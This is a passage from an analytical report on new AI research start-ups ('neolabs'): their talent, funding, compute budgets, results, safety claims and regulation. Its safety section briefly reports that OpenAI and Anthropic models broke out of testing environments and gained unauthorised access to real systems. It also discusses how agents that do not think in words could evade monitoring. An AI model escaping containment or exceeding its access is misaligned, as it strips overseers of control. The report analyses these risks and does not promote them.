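| Character.AI | August | Google: Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of 130 employees | about $2.7 billion | about 2.5 times the value of their shares in the previous round |

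This arrangement was faster than a normal takeover and easier to get past competition regulators. Even so, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, though it allowed the deal.

Character.AI's founders did best. Shazeer probably made hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Kahn. Inflection's and Adept's investors avoided a loss but earned almost nothing for the risk they took. Employees who stayed at any of the three companies lost their research leaders and much of their reason for joining.

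All three deals moved researchers from small employers to some of the largest companies in the world. Google's deal brought back Shazeer and De Freitas, who had both worked there before. Microsoft had relied on OpenAI for its most advanced models, but Suleyman has since built a research group there that Hurd lists among the employers taking DeepMind's share of European hiring. One independent laboratory disappeared, but a company that had mostly bought its frontier research began to do more of its own, so the number of serious employers may not have fallen.

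Large labs are still buying smaller companies. The Information reported that Anthropic had acquired the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million.

### The money

Joshi and colleagues value AI laboratories at $1.68 trillion in total. Companies that build general-purpose models account for 93.6% of that, or about $1.57 trillion, nearly all of it in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Specialists in biology, robotics, voice and other fields account for the remaining $108 billion.

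One of the four, Safe Superintelligence, is a neolab, but its last known valuation of $32 billion is only about 2% of the $1.68 trillion total. Radical found a smaller gap when it compared money raised instead of valuations. The frontier labs have raised nearly $400 billion, about ten times as much as the neolabs.

Neither figure measures where researchers work. OpenAI and Anthropic are worth so much partly because they have hundreds of millions of users or large business sales, and losing a tenth of their researchers would not cut their valuations by a tenth. At the other extreme, Safe Superintelligence accounts for 2% of NEA's total with only about 50 employees. But money does affect where people can go next, because a company that can spend $1.5 billion on one engineer can win back almost anyone willing to sell.

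### What ordinary staff do

Founders and stars are a small share of the people who change jobs. SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) measured how many employees were still at each lab two years after joining. Anthropic kept 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of its new staff a year and Meta lost 20%.

Even at the lower rate of 12% a year, a lab with 3,000 people would lose 360 of them annually, more than all the founders Leonis found across three continents. Whether talent is spreading out therefore depends mainly on where these unknown people go.

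SignalFire data reported by Fortune (2025) suggest that many of those who left went to Anthropic. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. These ratios don't show how many people moved. An eight-to-one ratio could mean 80 people moving one way and 10 the other, or eight people and one. The ratios also don't measure moves to neolabs, few of which existed when most of these people were changing jobs.

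Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) noted that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was hard to judge because both had small staffs and short histories. Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers people who joined by about mid-2023, when it had only a few hundred employees.

SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) covers people entering the industry but has no new retention figures for individual labs. Computer science graduates from leading American programmes in 2025 were twice as likely to call themselves founders as the class of 2022, and 45% less likely to get a job at one of 12 big technology companies. This could mean that talent is spreading out at the very start of people's careers. SignalFire instead points to a shortage of jobs. Big companies have cut entry-level hiring by about 65% since 2019 and early-stage start-ups by about 76%,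 so some graduates may call themselves founders because they can't find a job. Very few of these graduates will be training models near the frontier.

Over a longer period, researchers have moved towards large employers. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, covers 42,000 AI researchers whose publications were linked to American employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, and the later rise in moves out of universities came mostly from young researchers who joined large, established firms. After moving, they published 65% fewer papers a year on average. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found a similar shift towards top technology firms among 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020.

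Both studies' data end before the first neolabs were founded, so they cannot show whether the trend has reversed, but they do show how large a reversal would have to be. The definition of an established firm also matters a great deal. The first study requires at least 1,000 employees and 20 years in business, which would exclude OpenAI and Anthropic even now. A repeat of the study today with the same definition would count Shazeer's and Jumper's moves as talent leaving the incumbents.

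A more recent study, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), maps moves between companies in three major markets. It found that a few hub firms exchanged AI workers with many others, while most firms had only a few such links. The companies around each hub rarely exchanged people with one another. This is what one would expect if neolabs recruit from Google and OpenAI and lose people back to them, but seldom hire from each other. Thinking Machines fits this pattern well. But the map would look much the same whether a hub was losing people to dozens of new companies or hiring from them.

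Founders have started laboratories in the United States, China and Europe, but BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) found that AI specialists made about 12% fewer moves between countries in 2025 than in 2024, while the United States extended its lead. It will be harder for new laboratories in Paris or London to grow if fewer people move there from abroad.

### The figures that are missing

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, and that a small number of organisations increasingly built the frontier systems. These findings point towards concentration, but most neolabs were too young in 2025 to have finished a model. If they still have none near the frontier by the end of 2027, that will be much stronger evidence that they have not added to the places where frontier research happens.

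Most studies of people rely on online profiles, which researchers at secretive start-ups often don't update. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had 33 LinkedIn profiles but a reported staff of more than 50. A study that misses a third of a neolab's employees will make talent look more concentrated than it is. Job titles are also unreliable, since "member of technical staff" can mean someone who designed a frontier model or someone who joined last month.

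Settling the question would require a list of the people who have led a substantial part of a large training run, with each person's employer every year since about 2022. Leonis has a few thousand people in mind, which is few enough to trace. Anyone with that list could easily calculate the effective number of employers, $N$, and see whether it had risen. A rise from five to ten would mean that talent was spreading out in a way that mattered. If $N$ were still five after investors had funded 119 neolabs, the new companies would have changed very little.

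The list would also show how long people stay. A large lab can tolerate 50 departures to neolabs if 40 come back within two years, perhaps with better ideas. The people who joined the first big wave of neolabs in 2024 and early 2025 are now reaching the two-year mark. Their retention rate would be more informative than any of the founder counts, but nobody has published it.

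## Can a small lab compete without the large labs' compute and models?

So far, there are few results by which to judge the neolabs. Of the 29 in The Economist's count, under 35%, or at most ten, had released a commercial product by October 2026. Slightly more than half had published code, often as research demonstrations, Business Standard reported.

Neither figure is a good measure of research, because a lab can publish a trivial program or keep a major result secret. The companies are also very young. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, about two years after its founding, and OpenAI took two and a half years to produce the first GPT. Most of the 29 have not had that long. But OpenAI and Anthropic both published research in their first year, so youth is a poor excuse for a lab that has published nothing after two years.

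| Neolab | Age when judged | What it had made public |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 29 months (November 2026) | no model, paper or demonstration |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 20 months after its launch (October 2026) | Tinker, a service for adapting models, and research articles |
| AMI Labs | 8 months (September 2026) | a video-prediction result |
| River AI | 5 months (September 2026) | a service for adapting models |
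| Recursive Superintelligence | 4 months after its launch (September 2026) | no model, product or paper |
| Discovery Loop | 4 months (December 2026) | a count of its automated experiments |

The entries for AMI Labs, River AI and Recursive Superintelligence follow Huxiu, and the one for Safe Superintelligence follows FutureSearch.

### The strongest products and results

With Tinker, the customer writes the training program and supplies the data, and Thinking Machines' servers do the heavy computing. The service uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's own weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

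$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is a large table of the original weights, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If the short sides of $B$ and $A$ are 16 numbers long, the two tables together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Many customers can therefore share one copy of the large model, each with their own correction.

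River AI sells a similar service. According to Huxiu, a job that used to take a specialised team several months now takes 15 to 20 minutes, at a quarter to half the cost of closed alternatives. The time comparison favours River AI, since most of those months presumably went into infrastructure that a customer would build only once. Both companies avoid the cost of training a frontier model by starting from open-weight models trained by others.

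Thinking Machines has also done useful research on other developers' models. In September 2025 its researchers explained why a language model can give different answers to the same question even with its randomness switched off. Servers handle questions in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which a chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. They asked an open model the same question 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

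Inception Labs' 2025 paper on Mercury, a diffusion model for writing code, reported a speed of 1,109 tokens a second on an Nvidia H100 chip. That was up to ten times as fast as the large labs' speed-optimised models, at similar quality. The result shows that a small lab can beat larger ones on speed by using a different method, but the comparison was with the large labs' cheaper models, not their most capable ones.

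AMI Labs' system watches 16 seconds of video filmed from a person's point of view and predicts the next ten seconds, including how objects move and how the light changes, Huxiu reported. It is hard to compare with Google DeepMind's work without a score on a shared test. AMI planned to do only research in its first year, approach industrial partners after one or two years, and have a fairly general intelligent system within three to five, so it is not yet behind schedule.

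Recursive Superintelligence's first public project, still only a plan in September, is a system with the abilities of 50,000 doctors. The company wants it to read papers, design experiments and analyse the results, not to treat patients. Reflection AI, which is older, released Asimov in July 2025, when the company was a little over a year old. Asimov is an agent that answers questions about large codebases.

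Ineffable Intelligence and Periodic Labs have more to build before they can test their main ideas. Ineffable needs simulated worlds for its agents to learn in, and Periodic needs physical laboratories where robots can make and test new materials. Both companies date from 2025, so even a well-run project might have few results by now.

### How far apart the compute budgets are

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $201.9 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which uses the companies' filings. At that rate, about $2.2 billion a day, they would spend Safe Superintelligence's entire $8 billion in less than four days. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the companies build mostly for cloud customers and existing products, and their filings don't separate AI from other computing.

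For a fairer comparison, suppose a neolab's money has to last four years and 60% of it goes to compute. Suppose also that a tenth of the $205 billion Alphabet may spend this year goes to Google DeepMind's research and training.

| | Safe Superintelligence | AMI Labs | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $8 billion in total | $1.03 billion in total | $205 billion in 2026, for all of Alphabet |
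| Assumed share for research and training compute | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Years it has to last | four | four | one |
| Compute budget per year | $1.2 billion | $155 million | $20.5 billion |

On these assumptions, DeepMind has 17 times as much to spend as the richest neolab and more than 130 times as much as AMI Labs. The 10% is a guess. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their compute, which would replace the guess with a real figure.

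A neolab does not have to match DeepMind's whole budget, however, because it is betting on one idea while DeepMind pays for many. If DeepMind gave an unproven method 1% of its compute, it would spend $205 million a year on it. Safe Superintelligence could spend nearly six times that on a single idea, while AMI Labs could spend only three-quarters as much. At 5%, DeepMind would spend about $1 billion, almost as much as Safe Superintelligence could. The neolabs' budgets therefore look adequate because of the founders' claim that large labs neglect their methods, and most neolabs would lose their advantage as soon as a large lab took an interest in the same idea.

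### What Kaplan's figures mean for a small budget

The best evidence that compute matters less than these sums suggest comes from a large lab. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train.

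That number is easier to judge as a price. An H100 chip performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{per second}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds} \approx 69\ \text{million chip-hours}$$

At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million and use about 32,000 chips for three months. Discovery Loop, Ineffable and AMI Labs could each afford several such runs. Core Automation has raised $100 million and Noeri $110 million, so neither could afford one.

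In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that Kaplan's figure includes the training that follows pretraining, which makes it more impressive. But Vladimir Nesov, another commenter in the thread, pointed out that the figure applies only to "most" models, so the strongest ones, such as Fable, may have used more. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big model will take about $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations in pretraining alone. At the same price per operation, that would cost about $2.1 billion, more than almost any neolab has raised.

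The final training run is also only part of the cost. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic, unusually, publishes its loss curve and reveals three very strong internal models") explained that this is because a lab needs enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If a lab spent ten times as much on that work as on the final run, a model whose final run cost $140 million would cost about $1.5 billion in total.

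Kaplan's published figures support the founders' belief that a good idea can be worth more than a bigger model. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had practically the same pretraining loss, 0.904 on OpenAI's scale, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning had therefore raised the score more than better pretraining did.

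Jerry Tworek's work on o1 is one of the best arguments for backing a researcher with an unusual idea, but he developed it with OpenAI's compute. Kaplan's evidence likewise shows what algorithms can do for a lab that already has a lot of hardware to test them on.

An outside lab also has to know which algorithms to use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that Anthropic's stated reason was to keep out confidential details that might speed up its competitors' work. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 are worth about as much as tripling compute. If so, a neolab without them would have to spend about $420 million to match a $140 million run at Anthropic. Founders who left a large lab before 2026 may not know those methods, and those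 who do know them cannot legally take trade secrets with them.

### Research with models that nobody else can use

Large labs can use their newest models in their own research months before anyone else can buy them. The last three points on Anthropic's curves are unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reported that the November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The November model also has the lowest pretraining loss, and Kaplan confirmed that the model with the lowest loss is the strongest one Anthropic uses internally.

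Anthropic's internal model from September scored 181.8, higher than any model a neolab can buy in early December, so Anthropic's own researchers are at least two months ahead of the neolabs. OpenAI also has an unreleased model, which has a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The more research the models do, the more a few months matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed 46% of those they were given in October, up from 23% in March. A neolab can use agents too, so its disadvantage is the difference between the agents OpenAI uses and the ones on sale.

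A rough estimate is possible if OpenAI's lead over the public is about as long as Anthropic's. The success rate rose by about 3.3 percentage points a month, so agents that were two months behind would complete roughly 39% of the tasks. If a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks and the agents did their part instantly, the remaining work would allow this increase in output:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1 - p}$$

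Here $p$ is the share that the agents complete. Each researcher would get about 1.85 times as much done at OpenAI, where $p = 0.46$, and about 1.64 times as much at the neolab, where $p = 0.39$, so OpenAI's researchers would be about 13% more productive.

The real difference today is probably smaller, because people have to check the agents' work and much research doesn't divide into tasks of a few hours. The agents' performance is also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. METR saw the redacted evidence at Anthropic and said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Google found no significant acceleration of its research as a whole.

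An advantage of this kind could grow, though. If models speed up the research that produces the next models, a lab with a two-month lead will learn more in those two months with each new generation. Anthropic's index already shows a larger step from Fable 5.2 to the November internal model (6.9 points) than from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 (4.7). According to 机器之心, Dario Amodei has suggested that labs wait some days before using a new internal model for AI research, but that would hardly affect a months-long lead.

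The price of agents is a much smaller obstacle. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If all 43 people at Discovery Loop did the same for 250 working days, the company would pay about $26 million a year, or 2% of its seed round. OpenAI's heaviest users use $23,000 a day, Udinmwen reported, which would bring the bill to nearly $250 million. A neolab can afford the typical level of use for its whole staff but would struggle to pay for the heaviest. OpenAI pays only what its own models cost to run.

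### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

In November 2026 Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a small start-up, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture using an unreleased model that a large lab had given it access to. The conjecture had been one of the central open problems in quantum computing theory since 2008.

The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of an input is the change in the polynomial's value when that input flips, squared and averaged over all possible settings. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies at all, one input must have a fairly large influence, however many inputs there are. PSI's proof gives this bound:

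$$\max_i \text{Inf}_i(f) \ge \frac{c}{d^6}$$

Here $d$ is the polynomial's degree, and $c$ depends on how much its value varies. The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, so an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the next, and soon predict the answer for most random inputs. A quantum computer therefore cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer.

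According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model in its own research system, on its own infrastructure. The system produced a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice. In August, four Stanford researchers had proved a special case, for quantum algorithms that read their input in a fixed number of parallel rounds. They have since studied PSI's proof and called it "a huge result".

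PSI's share of the credit for the proof is unclear. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, accepted the proof but wrote that he did not know what role PSI's system had played compared with Anthropic's model. He was surprised that the large collection of proofs OpenAI released in October did not include the conjecture, because he assumed OpenAI had tried it. If he is right, either PSI's system or Anthropic's model provided something that OpenAI's attempt lacked. Running the same model without PSI's system would help show which.

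PSI did not need to train a frontier model to get this result, which makes it closer to what the newsletter for AI engineers called an agent lab than to a typical neolab. Mathematics suits such a company unusually well because Lean can check a proof with little compute and near certainty, whereas the only convincing test of a new way to train large models may be to train one. PSI's success is good evidence that small teams can do first-rate research with models they didn't train, but weaker evidence that they can use those models to build better ones.

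### New algorithms, large runs and borrowed models

Neolabs have the best chance if they look for new algorithms that they can test with little compute. LeCun's LeWorldModel trains in a few hours on one GPU, so a small team can try hundreds of variations. If one looks promising, the handful of neolabs with a billion dollars can now pay for a training run of $10^{26}$ operations to see whether it still works at a much larger size.

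Small labs may find it harder to profit from a discovery than to make it. A large lab can copy a published method and train a bigger model with it, as OpenAI did with Google's transformer. A small lab that keeps its method secret has more time to build a product, but investors and recruits have to trust its account of the results.

Labs that need repeated large training runs are in a worse position. By Radical Ventures' count, the frontier labs have raised about 27 times as much money as the neolabs that pursue general intelligence. A neolab may match this year's frontier models just as the large labs release the next ones. Radical's examples of this danger are Magic and Poolside, two start-ups that built coding models before OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code overtook them.

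A cheaper option is to start from an open-weight model and improve its later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of about 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 140.5, according to 机器之心. Naive.ai, a Chinese start-up founded by the Tsinghua professor Dai Jifeng, raised more than $500 million in six months to work on this kind of training, Huxiu reported. A small lab that takes this approach still needs good tasks and reliable rewards for its models, whereas Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments.

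Labs that depend on a rival's model can get results soonest but have the least control. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms have long barred customers from using their models' output to build competing models. Suppliers can also withdraw access. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice.

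Discovery Loop faces this risk because it uses frontier models for machine learning research, the field its suppliers compete in. It can at least switch suppliers. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on Anthropic's index, only three points below Fable 5.2, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. A company like PSI, whose best result came from a model that isn't on sale, would find it harder to get a replacement.

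## Do more independent labs make advanced AI safer?

A neolab could make AI safer without matching the large labs' models, for example by finding a better way to control AI models. Business Standard described safety as a research area that many of the new laboratories share. But its article names only one, Safe Superintelligence, that has made safety its main purpose. It describes the other company it discusses, Thinking Machines Lab, as having a different objective.

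### Stated aims and published work

| Neolab | Stated aim | Published safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | none by mid-November 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | AI that extends human will and judgement | an approach to releasing open models, a model card, rules of use |
| AMI Labs | AI that understands the real world and is controllable and safe | LeCun's 2022 design, which has room for built-in limits |
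| Discovery Loop | faster scientific progress | none; it has published only a count of its experiments |
| Recursive Superintelligence | AI that improves itself | none by September 2026 |

Only the first three mention safety or control in their main public statements, but the other two may be doing safety research privately.

Safe Superintelligence promises on its home page to advance its systems' abilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them, but it doesn't explain there how anyone would measure whether safety was ahead. When the company launched, the analyst Chirag Mehta complained that nobody could "meaningfully describe" safe superintelligence, according to Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches*. The company still hasn't published an answer two and a half years later.

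Thinking Machines has published much more. One of its co-founders, Lilian Weng, had been a vice-president of research at OpenAI with a focus on safety, according to Contrary Research. In July 2026 the company released Inkling, its first open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that people who build defences need to work with capable models, but wider access also helps people who want to misuse them. The company proposes releasing models in stages, starting with monitored access or vetted defenders and letting more people in only when the evidence supports it.

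The documents that came with Inkling are less detailed. In *Inkling*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, and saw "almost nothing of interest" in the description of the training data. The company has a use policy for its models but no practical way to enforce it against someone who runs a downloaded copy in private.

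### The case for a lab with nothing to sell

A large lab that falls behind its rivals can lose customers within weeks, so its managers have a reason to release a model before they have finished testing it. Safe Superintelligence has no customers, so if its researchers find a worrying fault, they can spend another six months on it without pressure from a sales team.

However, the company has promised protection only from "short-term" commercial pressure. Its investors have put in billions and will eventually want a return. Hetzner noted at the launch that the company had not said whether it would cap investors' profits, as OpenAI then did. Its plan to increase its compute tenfold suggests that it is in a hurry too.

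A lab without a product also has no users to find its mistakes. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations. A team that tests it in 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing the fault. A product with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases in that time. Thinking Machines Lab takes this side and wants to combine safety research with "careful real-world testing". Real-world testing works for faults that people can survive and correct, but it is a bad way to discover that a superintelligence doesn't follow instructions, because people may not be able to survive or correct that fault.

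Sutskever has moved some way towards gradual release. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it was useful for people to see powerful AI at work, because they find it hard to imagine otherwise. He also said his company might not go straight to superintelligence, as it had planned.

A model can also cause harm without being released. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. A lab with no product also has to test its models, so it could have the same kind of accident.

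Founders can also write a purpose into the company's charter. Discovery Loop and Thinking Machines are public benefit corporations, but so are OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that critics most often accuse of racing. CNBC later reported that xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status in 2024. Mira Murati's deciding vote on the Thinking Machines board probably protects the company's purpose better than its legal form does, but only as long as she wants to protect it.

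### Methods that may be easier to control

The best argument for new labs is that some of their methods might be safer than today's language models. LeCun makes this claim for his approach. In his 2022 design, a system predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one with the lowest cost. Developers can add a second cost for things it must avoid:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \left[ C_{\text{task}}(a) + C_{\text{guard}}(a) \right]$$

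Suppose a robot has to carry a hot pan across a kitchen. The direct route takes 10 seconds but passes close to a child, and a detour takes 14. The robot picks the route with the lowest penalty, which is the time in seconds plus 50 that the guard adds for passing near a person. The direct route's penalty is 60, so the robot takes the detour. An engineer can look up the 50 and change it. In a language model, any similar preference is spread across billions of weights, and nobody can simply look it up.

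The guard only works if the system detects the child. LeCun's models deliberately leave out detail, and if they leave out the child, the robot takes the direct route. Someone also has to think of everything the robot should avoid and describe it in a form the system can calculate. The design would make a robot's limits easier to inspect, but LeCun's company has not yet shown that it works in a system with broad abilities.

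Other neolabs' methods may be harder to control. Silver and Sutton acknowledged in their 2025 paper that agents that learn from their own experience could leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human data could make AI harder to interpret. Today's reasoning models write out much of their working in ordinary language, which people and monitoring software can read, but an agent that had never learned from human writing would have no reason to think in words. Silver and Sutton also saw a benefit in learning from experience, because an agent could notice that people were unhappy with its behaviour and adjust.

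### New entrants and the race

In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked for an international framework that could slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight, according to *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026). In September, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI called for slower development of increasingly capable AI, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Ten days that changed course of AI* (2026).

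A slowdown becomes harder to agree on as more companies have to take part. Suppose each of the five had a 95% chance of keeping to an agreed pause, whatever the others did. The chance that all five would keep to it would be 77%. Adding three neolabs that could also train a frontier model would lower that to 66%, and adding all 29 in The Economist's count, to 17%.

The last figure is too pessimistic, because most of the 29 could not train a frontier model and would not need to join. Inspectors could also monitor the few data centres big enough to train one, instead of every company that rents space in them. Even so, adding a few well-funded labs makes an agreement noticeably more fragile.

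*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams that each choose how much safety to give up in order to finish first. Extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to give up safety to catch up. On this model, Safe Superintelligence's secrecy might make the race a little safer. But its rivals can still see its funding and may overestimate its progress.

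Defenders of neolabs can also reply that their founders would otherwise be speeding up the large labs. Dean and Vinyals, for example, might still be working on Gemini. Nvidia can make only so many chips, so some that neolabs buy would otherwise have gone to bigger companies. This offsets part of the speedup from neolabs but probably not all, because some of the tens of billions of dollars that investors have added would not otherwise have gone into AI research. The large labs will also try to copy any better method that a neolab finds.

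Recursive Superintelligence, Inherent and Mirendil are the hardest to defend on safety grounds. If their method worked, people would have less time to examine each new version. Their founders could correctly reply that the large labs are already pursuing the same method with far more compute. This means the three small companies add little to the danger for now, but it is no reason to think they reduce it.

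### Who checks the work

The large labs get more outside scrutiny than neolabs, though that scrutiny is far from complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment. Nvidia is the outsider best known for examining Safe Superintelligence's work, but it was deciding whether to invest, which is a different question from whether the research is safe.

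A young lab can fairly say that it has no frontier model to evaluate and that publishing its methods would help competitors. But METR's work shows that a company can let evaluators see confidential material without publishing it. Safe Superintelligence could ask an independent team to check how it contains its models without revealing its secrets to Google.

### Coxon and Benton

Some researchers who feared the race left without founding a competitor. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X on 8 September 2026, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that he had spent three years on pretraining research at the two companies, so he had worked on making the models more capable rather than on their safety. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger,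 who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any shares. This makes his motives more credible, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. His evidence is more limited, because he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals. He warned that a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". That claim is about incentives, so it applies to a new lab as soon as the lab has a real chance of winning.

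Joe Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic, left in late August and announced on 11 September that he was joining METR to evaluate AI risks independently. He thought that companies were "underinvesting in safety" and that one could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, according to Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026). He wants companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement, report accidents and near misses, meet minimum safety standards, and let independent assessors confirm that they do.

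Neolabs could do all of this, and the demand to disclose progress on self-improvement suits some of them better than most large labs. Discovery Loop has met a small part of that demand by publishing how many automated experiments it has run, but it has not published how much they improved its systems.

Coxon and Benton had much less to gain from their decisions than the founders, whose shares may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. That is a good reason to take their warnings about the race seriously, but it doesn't settle whether a new lab can help. An evaluator sees only what companies agree to show and may not be free to publish all of it, as METR found at Anthropic. An evaluator also can't build a safer kind of AI, as a founder might. The two kinds of work would complement each other if more founders invited evaluators into their labs.

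### Which laws reach a neolab

Three laws set specific duties for developers of the most capable models. The first test in each law is how much computing was used to train the model, and two of the laws also use the developer's revenue.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that trains one must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish staff who report serious dangers. Only companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models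 they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, has the same two thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 had no revenue test. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, so it could have applied to a well-funded neolab with no revenue.

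Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer's revenue does not matter. Once such a model is on the European market, its developer has to evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Safe Superintelligence has billions of dollars but has never sold anything, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia investit 5 Md$ dans Safe Superintelligence* ("Nvidia invests $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence"). The heavier duties in California and New York therefore cannot apply to it, whatever it trains. Nvidia's revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled the company. If Safe Superintelligence did a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, which it could easily afford, it would owe California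 the lighter duties. But SB 53's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. Staff who suffer retaliation can still sue.

Thinking Machines is a useful comparison because it has published the size of its model. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters at work on each token, $N$, by the number of training tokens, $D$, and by six, since each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time, and it trained on 45 trillion tokens:

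$$6ND = 6 \times (4.1 \times 10^{10}) \times (4.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

This is about 11% above the European threshold and about a ninth of the American one. The margin over the European threshold is small enough that the company might dispute having crossed it, although any further training would add to the total.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
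|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | more than $10^{26}$ | more than $10^{26}$ | more than $10^{25}$ |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | more than $500 million | more than $500 million | none |
| Safe Superintelligence | lighter duties at most | lighter duties at most, from 2027 | none until it offers a model in Europe |
| Thinking Machines, for Inkling | not covered | not covered | presumed systemic risk |

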